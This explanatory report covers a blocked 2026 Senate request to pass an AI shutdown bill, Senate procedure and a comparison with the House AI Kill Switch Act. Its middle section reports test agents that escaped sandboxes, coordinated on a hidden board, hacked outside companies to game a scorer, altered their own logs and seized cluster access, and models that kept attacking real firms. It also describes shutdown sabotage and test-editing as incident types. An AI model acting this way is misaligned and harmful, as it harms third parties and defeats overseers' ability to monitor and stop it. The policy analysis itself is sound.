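# The blocked US Senate request to pass an AI emergency shutdown bill, September 2026

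## What happened in the Senate on 16 September 2026, and how could one senator stop the bill?

On the evening of Wednesday 16 September 2026, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked the United States Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act at once, by unanimous consent. The bill would have required companies that sell advanced artificial intelligence models in the United States to build in a way to shut them down. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. Under the Senate's rules, a single objection blocks such a request, so the Senate took no vote and the bill neither passed nor failed.

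The Senate as a body decided nothing, though many headlines suggested it had. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) is typical, and even the title of Kennedy's own press release, which Targeted News Service carried the same day, began "Senate blocks Kennedy bill". *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (Touchberry, 2026) names the right senator, but an objection does not kill a bill. Anadolu Agency's Turkish headline, *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*, may have the most careful wording. It refers to a blocked request for a vote on the bill, although Kennedy had actually asked the Senate to pass the bill without a vote.

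### The senators and their terms

Kennedy entered the Senate in January 2017 and is not related to the former president of the same name. Paul, a senator since 2011, is the chamber's best-known libertarian. He opposes most new federal regulation and has a long record of objecting when colleagues try to pass it quickly.

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The argument in the Senate was about advanced models, the most capable general-purpose ones, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. "Advanced" has no agreed definition, and each bill on the subject sets its own.

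A shutdown switch, which senators and journalists nearly always call a "kill switch", is any technical means a developer can use to stop a model from running. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) pointed out six days before Kennedy's request that there is no physical button for this. A company can turn off individual servers, but the strongest systems run across many computers at once.

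Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. One way people expect it to arrive is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems helps to build a stronger one. According to The Express Tribune, Kennedy's worst case was that this process could put a model beyond effective human control.

Kennedy's bill is easy to confuse with the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. The House bill would let the government order a shutdown after a serious incident, according to Lieu's office. Kennedy wanted to leave that decision to the companies.

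### The exchange on the floor

On Tuesday, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Kennedy would bring forward a shutdown measure the next day. On the floor, Kennedy summarized the bill by saying that any advanced model for sale in the United States "has got to have a kill switch". He then asked for unanimous consent.

Paul asked Kennedy to change the request so that the Senate would instead set up a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligence, according to Anadolu Agency, which drew on reporting by the Washington newspaper The Hill. Kennedy objected to the change, arguing that another congressional study could delay action further, The Express Tribune reported. Paul held that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements on it, and his objection to the bill blocked the request.

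Each man rejected the other's proposal, so the Senate approved neither. If Kennedy had accepted the change and no other senator had objected, the Senate would have approved a study committee on superintelligence that evening.

### The ordinary route of a bill

Most bills never pass the Senate, and those that do usually take months. After a senator introduces a bill, the presiding officer refers it to the committee that handles its subject. The committee can hold hearings, amend the text and vote to send it to the full Senate, but most often it does nothing. A bill that comes out of committee goes onto the Calendar of Business, the list of measures ready for the full Senate to consider. The majority leader, who in September 2026 was John Thune of South Dakota, chooses which of them to bring up.

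He does so with a motion to proceed, a proposal that the Senate start considering a particular bill. Senators can usually debate both that motion and the bill itself for as long as they like. The Senate normally forces an end to debate through a procedure called cloture. Sixteen senators sign a cloture motion, the Senate lets a day pass, and then three-fifths of all senators (60, when no seat is vacant) must vote in favour. Up to thirty more hours of debate can follow. On a contested bill the leader may have to go through this twice, once for the motion to proceed and once for the bill. The final vote on passage needs only a simple majority, but determined opponents can keep a bill with 55 supporters from reaching that vote.

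Two votes from September 2025 show how the 60-vote threshold works. On 19 September, a government funding bill failed despite a 47 to 45 majority. Senators had agreed by unanimous consent that it would need 60 votes (Congressional Record, 2025). On 29 September, a motion to close debate on the Eliminate Shutdowns Act, which concerned government shutdowns, not AI, failed by 37 to 61 (Congressional Record, 2025).

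The Senate Press Gallery's (2026) floor schedule for the week of Kennedy's request listed a cloture motion on the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, a cryptocurrency bill, coming due on Tuesday 15 September at 2:15 p.m. A bill with the leader's backing gets a slot like that, but Kennedy's bill had none.

Even if the Senate had passed Kennedy's bill by unanimous consent, the House would still have had to pass the same text. The president would then have had to sign it, or two-thirds of both chambers would have had to override his veto.

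### What a unanimous consent request skips

The request would have let the bill skip committee, the calendar, the motion to proceed, cloture and the vote on passage. The presiding officer asks whether anyone objects, and if nobody does, the bill passes. Nobody counts votes, and only a handful of senators need to be in the room.

The Senate does most of its minor business by unanimous consent. On 29 April 2026, Paul asked for unanimous consent that senators could speak for up to ten minutes each, and the presiding officer gave the standard reply in the Congressional Record, "Without objection, it is so ordered." Senators used the same procedure one evening in early August to recognise the centenary of Northwest Mississippi Community College, according to the Senate Press Gallery (2026). They also used it to congratulate the University of Michigan's football team and, in the same batch, to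 repeal the standing orders on flowers in the Senate chamber, according to a log from the Senate Periodical Press Gallery.

Substantive bills can also pass this way if no senator objects. The leaders' staff normally check with every senator's office in advance. A senator can place a hold by privately telling the leader that they would object, and the leader then leaves the bill off the list. Kennedy made a less common kind of request, in which a senator asks publicly on the Senate floor despite having good reason to expect an objection.

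How such a request runs is clearest from another exchange on that same day in April, in which Paul was the one asking. A federal restriction prevented the city of Paducah, Kentucky, from giving a youth club the three and a half acres on which its building stands, and a House bill, H.R. 1276, would have lifted it. The transcript at congress.wiki (2026) has the whole request. Paul asked the Senate

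- to discharge the committee that had the bill, in other words to take the bill out of its hands;
- to proceed to the bill's immediate consideration, which does away with the motion to proceed and any cloture vote on it;
- to treat the bill as read a third time and passed (any senator can otherwise insist that the three readings of a bill take place on three separate days);
- to lay the motion to reconsider on the table, so that nobody could reopen the result.

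Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said he was "reserving the right to object", which allows a senator to speak before deciding whether to object. He proposed modifying the request so that the Senate would also pass his own bill, which would require sellers of internet-connected appliances to disclose any camera or recording capability. Cruz called it the "Spy Fridge" bill and gave Paul the choice of passing both bills or neither. Paul objected to the modification. The presiding officer then asked whether anyone objected to the original request, and Cruz did, so neither bill passed.

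The exchange on 16 September followed the same steps: a request, a proposed modification, a refusal of the modification, and an objection to the original request. Paul, whose own request had been blocked under the same rule less than five months earlier, was now in Cruz's position.

A senator can object without giving a reason or having a second senator's support, so an objection shows very little about opinion in the chamber. The exchange put two senators on record, one on each side, but did not record the views of the other 98. Some of them may have been relieved that Paul objected first. The outcome does not show that the Senate rejected the bill, or that a single holdout blocked a popular one. Cruz described his appliance bill in that second way when he claimed the support of 99 senators, but nobody made such a claim for the AI Emergency Button Act.

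### The bill's formal status

The AI Emergency Button Act's number, its cosponsors, if any, and the exact wording of Kennedy's request remain unclear. The Express Tribune and Anadolu Agency name the bill but give none of these details.

Kennedy likely introduced the bill on the same day he asked the Senate to pass it, but this is also uncertain. According to Stanciuc, that was his plan on Tuesday, but that doesn't confirm he did so on Wednesday. If he did, no committee had begun work on the bill, so there had been no hearing or committee vote, and his request would not have needed the discharge step in Paul's April request. Senators in that position usually ask for immediate consideration of a bill "introduced earlier today". The bill's number would also be higher than S. 5271, because the Senate numbers its bills in order of introduction and had already reached that number in early August,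 according to the Senate Press Gallery's log.

The date affects how fair Paul's complaint about haste was. The complaint is fairer if senators had only a few hours with the bill than if it had sat in committee for a year. Kennedy was probably asking 99 colleagues to approve a national requirement on the day its text became public.

The objection did not change the bill's status. Anadolu Agency reported that senators can still bring such a bill to the floor through other procedures and vote on it. If Kennedy did introduce the bill, it stays pending until the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when every bill that has not become law lapses. The U.S. Senate's *Calendar of Business* (2025) gives 3 January 2025 as the start of that two-year Congress. Until it ends, Kennedy can repeat his request on any day when the Senate is doing business, and Paul or any other senator can object again. After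 that, a senator would have to introduce the bill again under a new number.

### Why senators make requests they expect to lose

Kennedy had little hope of success. "There's no appetite in my caucus to do anything", he said of his fellow Republicans in Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), which called his attempt a long shot. Stanciuc reported that the Associated Press had heard from both parties in Congress that Tuesday that no AI bill would move. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, pointed out that Congress had not even finished a budget. On the morning of the request, Everett and Gold wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that the window for acting before the November midterm elections was "essentially shut".

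In that situation, a unanimous consent request is one of the few things a senator can do alone. Kennedy could not set the Senate's schedule or make a committee hold a hearing, but he could take a few minutes on the floor to ask for the bill to pass. To block it, another senator then had to come to the chamber and object aloud, whereas a hold would have stopped the bill out of public view. The request also gave Kennedy something to show voters, and his press release that day linked to a video of his remarks.

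Senators can also use such requests to bargain. Cruz tried to trade a land transfer for an appliance bill, and Paul's offer of a study committee was also a kind of bargain, but neither deal went through.

A measure blocked by one senator can still pass later, as a recent resolution of Kennedy's did. In November 2025 he began pressing for a resolution to withhold senators' pay during government shutdowns, and the Senate Rules Committee backed it unanimously in December. In March 2026 he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, objected without giving a reason. The objection delayed the resolution by about two months. In May it returned by the ordinary route, and senators voted 99 to 0 for cloture and then passed it by voice vote, according to *Senate passes Kennedy resolution to halt senators’ pay during government shutdowns*, a release from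 Sen. John Kennedy's office.

The comparison makes the AI bill's prospects look better than they were, though. A committee had unanimously approved the pay resolution before Kennedy asked for consent, and the resolution concerned only the Senate's own members, so it needed neither the House nor the president. It also got floor time, which only the leadership could give. In September Kennedy had none of these advantages, and he said his own party did not want to act.

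He also faced an opponent, Paul, who had a settled view of what unanimous consent is for. Paul had objected in December 2023 to a bill that would have made carmakers keep AM radio in new cars, and in December 2024 to a bill on detecting drones. In the April exchange, Cruz read out the titles of fifteen Commerce Committee bills and complained that Paul was holding up nearly twenty. Paul later explained at length that a land transfer for a youth club was suitable for unanimous consent because it was local and changed no policy, but that national rules with fines attached were different. He said "a nationwide regulation on cars shouldn't be adopted without debate".

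Paul may not always draw this line in good faith. A senator who dislikes regulation on principle will think most regulatory bills need more debate, and the debate he asks for may never happen because the leadership has no time for it. But he was at least consistent. The day after he stopped Kennedy's request, he told reporters that imposing rules on a whole industry in a single day on the floor would be "crazy", according to Fox News. This was his April argument applied to AI. Less than three weeks later, he also blocked a request from senators of both parties to fast-track the Kids Online Safety Act, as Charles (2026) reported on 5 October in *Rand Paul Blocks Bipartisan Senate Push to Fast-Track Federal Online Censorship Legislation*.

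## Why was Congress discussing an AI shutdown law in September 2026?

Over the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that models they were testing had broken into the computers of outside organisations. Then, on the weekend before Kennedy's request, the heads of three AI companies called for the industry to slow down. These two developments explain most of the attention Congress gave AI that week. They relate less closely to Kennedy's bill, because the incidents involved models that went beyond their limits during tests, whereas Kennedy feared a model that nobody could stop.

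### June: controls without a law

Congress was under some pressure even before the incidents became public, because the White House had begun to act on AI releases without it. At the start of June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order asking companies to share new models with the government for evaluation before wider release, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026). Companies can decline. In *Warner Statement on Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2026), Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the order a "rehash" of older proposals.

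Besides asking, the administration used export controls that same month to make Anthropic, the company behind Claude, withdraw two of its models, and it managed the launch of OpenAI's newest one. By 27 June, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), executives who had supported Trump because he promised to leave AI alone were asking for formal rules. Some thought the improvised controls were worse than anything the Biden administration had proposed.

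Members of Congress from both parties wanted more information, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reported, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, was preparing a House bill to require testing of the most advanced models. On 4 August, Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators asked the administration what standards it was using to judge whether a model threatened national security, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Warner's office.

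### The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an AI system had broken into its infrastructure. The company did not know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its own models were responsible: GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release.

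OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. To see the most the models could do, the company switched off the safeguards that normally keep them from dangerous hacking. It also ran them without direct internet access. Some of the test's 898 tasks may be impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them before the incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

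The models got around the restrictions and onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and broke in to get it. At first this looked like an attempt to steal the answers. On 26 August, OpenAI published its full investigation, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent one. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents (running copies of a model that take actions on their own) had exchanged 70,000 messages on a board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. About 700 of them joined the attack.

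By that point the agents already had a way to produce the answers. They reasoned that the automatic scorer might reject answers obtained by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. Some also tampered with the logs of their own actions. OpenAI found that none of this helped them, because its version of the scorer did not check how an agent got its answer.

The damage was fairly small. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took what OpenAI calls "limited private data", and obtained login details for the company's messaging platform. They also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI's customers lost no data. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, judged the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and pointed out that the same behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have done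 much more harm.

For anyone considering a shutdown law, the order of events matters more than the damage. OpenAI's timeline, with one detail from Forlini, runs as follows:

- In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with later problems did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered.
- On 4 July, heavy agent activity crashed the software that hosted the board. OpenAI rebuilt the software, which wiped the board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new board.
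- From 10 to 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face.
- From 13 to 19 July, they attacked OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, a large group of linked computers.
- On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it began stopping the test runs. It traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents the next day.

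OpenAI therefore had the means to stop its models throughout, and started to use them on the day its alarm went off. It later deactivated and encrypted the research model. It also paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). But in early July the company didn't know it had anything to stop, so a law requiring a shutdown switch would probably have made no difference to the attack on Hugging Face.

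No law required OpenAI to tell anyone, either. California and New York have passed laws on reporting AI incidents, but they apply only to incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Booth. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored his state's law, said that the version the legislature originally passed would have covered this case, and that lobbying by OpenAI and others had weakened it.

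On 23 July, two days after the disclosure, Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House, and Lieu cited the hack as a reason. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described a wider push for incident reports and compulsory testing. That week, "kill switch" also referred to the possibility that Washington could cut foreign governments off from American models. Those governments had started to worry about this, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on such talk.

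### The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents found in 141,006 test runs. The company found a fourth in August and disclosed it on 9 September, after a wider search of roughly 481 million records revealed nothing else as serious.

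In all four, Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access and asked to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional target. Anthropic and an outside firm that built the tests had left the internet connection open by mistake, so Claude, unlike OpenAI's models, did not have to break out of anything.

| Model | What it did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and carried on after recognising that the company was real | It took login details, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
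| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers download from | The software ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and Claude used stolen login details to enter a security company's database |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped once it concluded that the company was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems in January 2026, after trying and failing to abort its task | Anthropic's preliminary view is that this was no worse than the other three |

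Anthropic's judgement of these events became harsher over the summer. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had acted on false information. On 9 September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. When the company reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they were reckless in pursuing a task. The research model that stopped may have done so by chance, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

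In the same assessment, Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight, whereas in OpenAI's case hundreds of agents worked together and some altered their logs. Newer Claude models behaved better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, taking a severely harmful action in roughly 30% of runs, against 80% for Mythos 5. A rate of 30% is still high, and Anthropic is unsure how well a simulation predicts real-world behaviour.

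In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

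### How close this came to a model nobody can stop

Nothing OpenAI or Anthropic disclosed that summer matches Kennedy's worst case of self-improving AI beyond human control. Their models were trying to pass tests, and OpenAI was able to stop its agents once it knew about them.

Two of OpenAI's findings are more relevant to shutdown. The agents had administrator access to a cluster inside the company. Software with that much control over the machines around it could in principle interfere with an attempt to turn it off. Some agents had also stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and login details that might be useful to the group. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

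Experts disagreed about what kind of warning it was. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, asked Booth what to expect from much more powerful models if developers could not contain this one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a group that backed the House bill, thought even the best containment might not be enough in future. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, saw a more ordinary security failure. She used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, which operators often physically disconnect from the internet. She noted that OpenAI's test environment had never really been sealed.

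Khlaaf's explanation accounts for how the models got out, but it accounts less well for why they then attacked another company, since an open connection does not make a model do that. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that models had escaped test environments before and that the company could not patch every hole a creative model might find. The day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, it revealed that it had shut down another model running inside the company after finding that the model had escaped its restricted environment. That case supports both sides, because the containment failed but OpenAI was still able to shut the model down.

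### The weekend of 12 September

Five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California called for a slowdown before the company heads did. In *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, dated 3 September, Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026) called the incidents alarming.

On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said the industry must slow down. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed the same day, and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, added his support, according to Stanciuc. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, described all three as wanting more government oversight. Rahm Emanuel, Barack Obama's first White House chief of staff, said no industry or chief executive had ever asked him for regulation.

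The three men agreed on a direction, but their companies had asked for slightly different things. In its assessment of 9 September, Anthropic supported "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development". This would mean that the leading companies slowed down together, with outsiders able to check, so that safety research had time to catch up. OpenAI had written in August of "pacing capabilities when needed" to keep its safeguards ahead of the risks. That is a looser commitment, because OpenAI would decide for itself when pacing was needed. It is less clear what Musk supported.

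Kennedy's bill also differed from a slowdown, which would affect how quickly companies build stronger models. The bill would have required only that companies could turn their models off, a more modest demand and perhaps an easier one for them to accept.

On Monday 14 September, Trump responded by dismissing efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy" and said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). His position was surprising because his own administration had forced a company to withdraw two models three months earlier. Vice President JD Vance was also cautious about new rules, and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House. Even if the Senate had passed Kennedy's bill, the House would have been unlikely to pass it and Trump unlikely to sign it.

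### What Congress expected to do

The Associated Press spoke to members of Congress that week and found some in both parties who thought more guardrails were necessary, but hardly any who expected to pass them. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Warner, a former technology executive. His remark implied that AI models breaking into companies that summer had not been serious enough to make Congress act.

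They had reason to doubt that Congress would act. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safer, but little came of it. A children's online safety bill had also stalled repeatedly. The Associated Press found that Congress could move fast in a crisis, as it had during the 2008 financial collapse and the COVID-19 pandemic. In both cases, though, the president wanted action.

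House Democrats met privately on Tuesday 15 September to discuss AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont arranged a briefing with experts for his colleagues on Wednesday. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat running for re-election, was campaigning for sweeping federal action. The split over regulation only partly followed party lines. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a Trump ally, were both due to speak at the same AI conference in Washington that Tuesday, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack the week before. On the morning of Kennedy's request, Touchberry (2026) reported in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* that Democrats were generally readier to regulate but that both parties were divided internally. McDaniel (2026) wrote in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that more lawmakers were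 willing to regulate than before, but that they had no quick way to do it.

Members who wanted a law also wanted different ones. Besides Kennedy's bill, the proposals then in circulation included:

- a bill from Sanders to ban superintelligence;
- a bipartisan bill from Hawley on national security, civil liberties and protections for workers;
- Warner's "Framework for America's AI Future", a broad agenda on infrastructure, competition, safety and jobs, which he presented on the Senate floor on 21 July, the same day as OpenAI's disclosure, according to Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026);
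- the AI Kill Switch Act in the House;
- a House bill that Moran introduced in June to create a federal system for reporting AI incidents;
- a House plan from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, which Politico called very different from the AI Kill Switch Act;
- the compulsory testing that Gottheimer had been working on.

Moran's reporting bill probably fitted the summer's events best. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. When Anthropic told two of the affected organisations in July that Claude had broken into their systems, neither had noticed. Compulsory testing fitted less well, because all these break-ins happened during tests. A shutdown switch is useful only after someone has discovered the problem, which the companies and the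 affected organisations repeatedly failed to do promptly.

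## What would the bill have required, and how does it compare with other shutdown rules?

The AI Emergency Button Act would have required a built-in shutdown switch, but little else about it is certain. News reports did not quote its text, so nearly everything known about it comes from Kennedy's floor remarks and press release.

The House's AI Kill Switch Act is much better documented. Lieu posted fifteen pages of bill text, with thresholds, deadlines and fines, and parts of it differ from its supporters' descriptions. Kennedy's bill can also be compared with two older rules: a shutdown duty that California's legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed, and a European Union requirement for a "stop" button that companies do not yet have to provide.

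### What Kennedy said his bill would do

On the floor, Kennedy applied the duty to anyone who wants to "sell an advanced AI model" in the country, according to The Express Tribune. His press release, as carried by Targeted News Service, applied it to AI developers. Both wordings cover OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell the models they build. Some developers, however, give their models away by publishing the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can then run the model. These developers may sell nothing, so a duty on sellers could miss them. The press release's wording would cover them, but they have no way to switch off copies on other people's machines.

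The bill most likely applied to at least some models that existed in September 2026, because Kennedy described the models it covered as "advanced". Anadolu Agency, in Turkish, described them as "superintelligent", which would probably have excluded every model then on sale. But its description came from a translated summary of another newspaper's report, so Kennedy's own words are better evidence. He did not define "advanced" on the floor, so it is unclear how many models the bill would have covered, or whether Paul was right that it was too broad.

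He was clearest that the companies, and not the federal government, would decide when to use the switch. Fox News described the switch as being for "rogue AI", which fits Kennedy's concern about a system that people can no longer control, but neither phrase amounts to a technical requirement. Several basic points remain unknown:

- whether "shut down" meant stopping every running copy, cutting off customers, halting training, or all of these;
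- how quickly the switch had to work, and whether anyone had to test it;
- whether the duty extended to models that a company uses only inside its own offices;
- which agency, if any, would have enforced the duty, and with what penalties;
- when the duty would have started.

A shutdown law adds something if it sets a standard for the off switch, lets someone outside the company check it, or punishes companies that don't have one. Kennedy mentioned none of these in the remarks reporters quoted, though the bill may have dealt with all of them. If it dealt with none, it would have changed very little, because the leading companies can already turn off the servers they control, as OpenAI did in July.

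### Which companies the House bill covers

The posted text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The secretary of homeland security would carry it out through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the department's cyber defence agency. The copy on Lieu's site leaves the bill number blank, but *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a page on the campaign site 5 Calls, gives it as H.R. 9917.

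The bill applies to a company only if it meets all three of these conditions:

- It operates a covered AI system, or a larger system that has one inside it. A covered system is one whose developer used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing.
- It makes that technology available to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
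- Together with its affiliates, it took in at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

Press accounts differ on whether a company would have to meet both of the bill's financial thresholds or only one. The Next Web wrote that the rules would cover firms earning at least $500 million a year from AI and "also" cover models trained with at least $100 million of computing power, which suggests that either would be enough. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* treated both as required, and the bill's text supports that reading. The bill would therefore not cover a start-up that spends $300 million on training and earns $50 million, or a company that earns $2 billion from a model that cost $20 million to train. The second gap is more worrying if developers learn to train dangerous models cheaply.

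Because the threshold is set in dollars, the amount of computing power it allows also changes with prices. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour for one AI chip, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours. If the price falls to $1, a developer can use 100 million chip-hours without crossing the threshold. The text refers to the "prevailing" price but doesn't specify the date for determining it.

The revenue condition is also ambiguous. If "such technology" means one particular model, every new release would fall outside the bill until at least the following January, because a new model has no revenue from the previous year. The more natural reading is that a company adds up revenue from all its covered systems, since otherwise the bill would leave out the newest and strongest models, but the drafters could have made this clear.

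The bill would require CISA to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. CISA would have to weigh the burden on small businesses, the need to include companies whose work could advance AI for cyber, chemical, biological or nuclear purposes, and how developers release their model weights. The last factor would give CISA some room to address downloadable models, although a developer that only publishes weights and hosts nothing seems to fall outside the original definition. The bill would exempt companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

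A cloud company that hosts another developer's model could also meet all three conditions. Covering the host would be useful because it controls the machines, but two companies could then have the same duty for the same model, and the bill's text does not divide the work between them.

### The controls the House bill requires

Within the same 90 days, CISA would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

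1. stop inference, which means stop the trained model from running and producing answers or actions;
2. end users' access to it;
3. suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the secretary identifies as posing a risk of a serious incident, or of breaking the law or the company's terms of service;
4. shut the system down.

The bill does not explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping its inference. A shutdown might also include the software around the model, such as the tools that let it act on other computers, and it might include training. CISA would have to settle this in its rule.

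The bill's list of required abilities does not include throttling, which means slowing a model down without stopping it. Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), however, said developers would have to be able to "throttle" their models as well as suspend them or shut them down. The bill requires CISA only to consider whether to require a graduated set of responses, and the agency could decide against it. These responses could include limiting a model's speed, users or computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the work that depends on it to an earlier version.

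Considering graduated steps seems sensible. If a hospital's software relies on a model, a sudden shutdown may do more harm than a slowdown, and the bill separately requires CISA to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The law would work quite differently without the graduated steps, so it is odd that the text leaves them optional when the sponsors treat them as central.

The bill's text also doesn't say how quickly a shutdown must happen. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reported that companies would have to ensure their systems could be "immediately" powered off, and Semafor wrote of shutting models down "at short notice", but the abilities the bill requires include nothing equivalent to either phrase. As written, the bill would allow a switch that took two days to work, though CISA might add a time limit.

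The bill's posted text does not require companies to test the shutdown switch, although 5 Calls tells supporters that companies would have to submit systems for "mandatory testing before deployment". CISA would publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days, a deadline three months after the one for the compulsory rule. It could also investigate and demand documents. An audit would become mandatory only after a company confirms that it has carried out an emergency order, too late to find a faulty switch before the order is issued.

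Lieu's office listed support from several groups that campaign on AI risk, including ControlAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, but no AI developer was on the list. The office also cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters favoured a guaranteed ability to shut these systems down. That level of support for an off switch is believable, but the poll is much weaker evidence of whether voters want the homeland security secretary to control it or would accept the disruption from a shutdown.

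### What counts as an incident, and what the government could do

The government's emergency power starts with a "covered incident". The text defines this as any of the following, if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- the model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- the model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
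- the model conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill set a surprisingly low bar for incidents, since only one of the four kinds that would let the department act requires any damage. Tom's Hardware reported that the department could act when a deployed model "causes catastrophic harm". The Next Web called the bar for action high, "at least on paper", and it is high for companies, because few earn $500 million from such systems.

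Loss of control is the broadest category. The bill's examples, such as a model altering its safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, follow the word "including", so other cases count too. If a customer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent instead edits the test that detected the bug so that the program appears to work, the agent has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended. Read literally, the definition covers this, and the company would have to report it within 15 days of becoming aware of it. CISA would receive many trivial reports unless its rule narrowed the definition.

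The secretary could use the power only after determining that an incident "has occurred", so it is narrower than its supporters suggest. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The words "credible risk" appear only in the passage on graduated responses, which CISA may or may not adopt. The broad definition of an incident partly makes up for this, since a model that hides something from its monitors would count before it hurt anyone.

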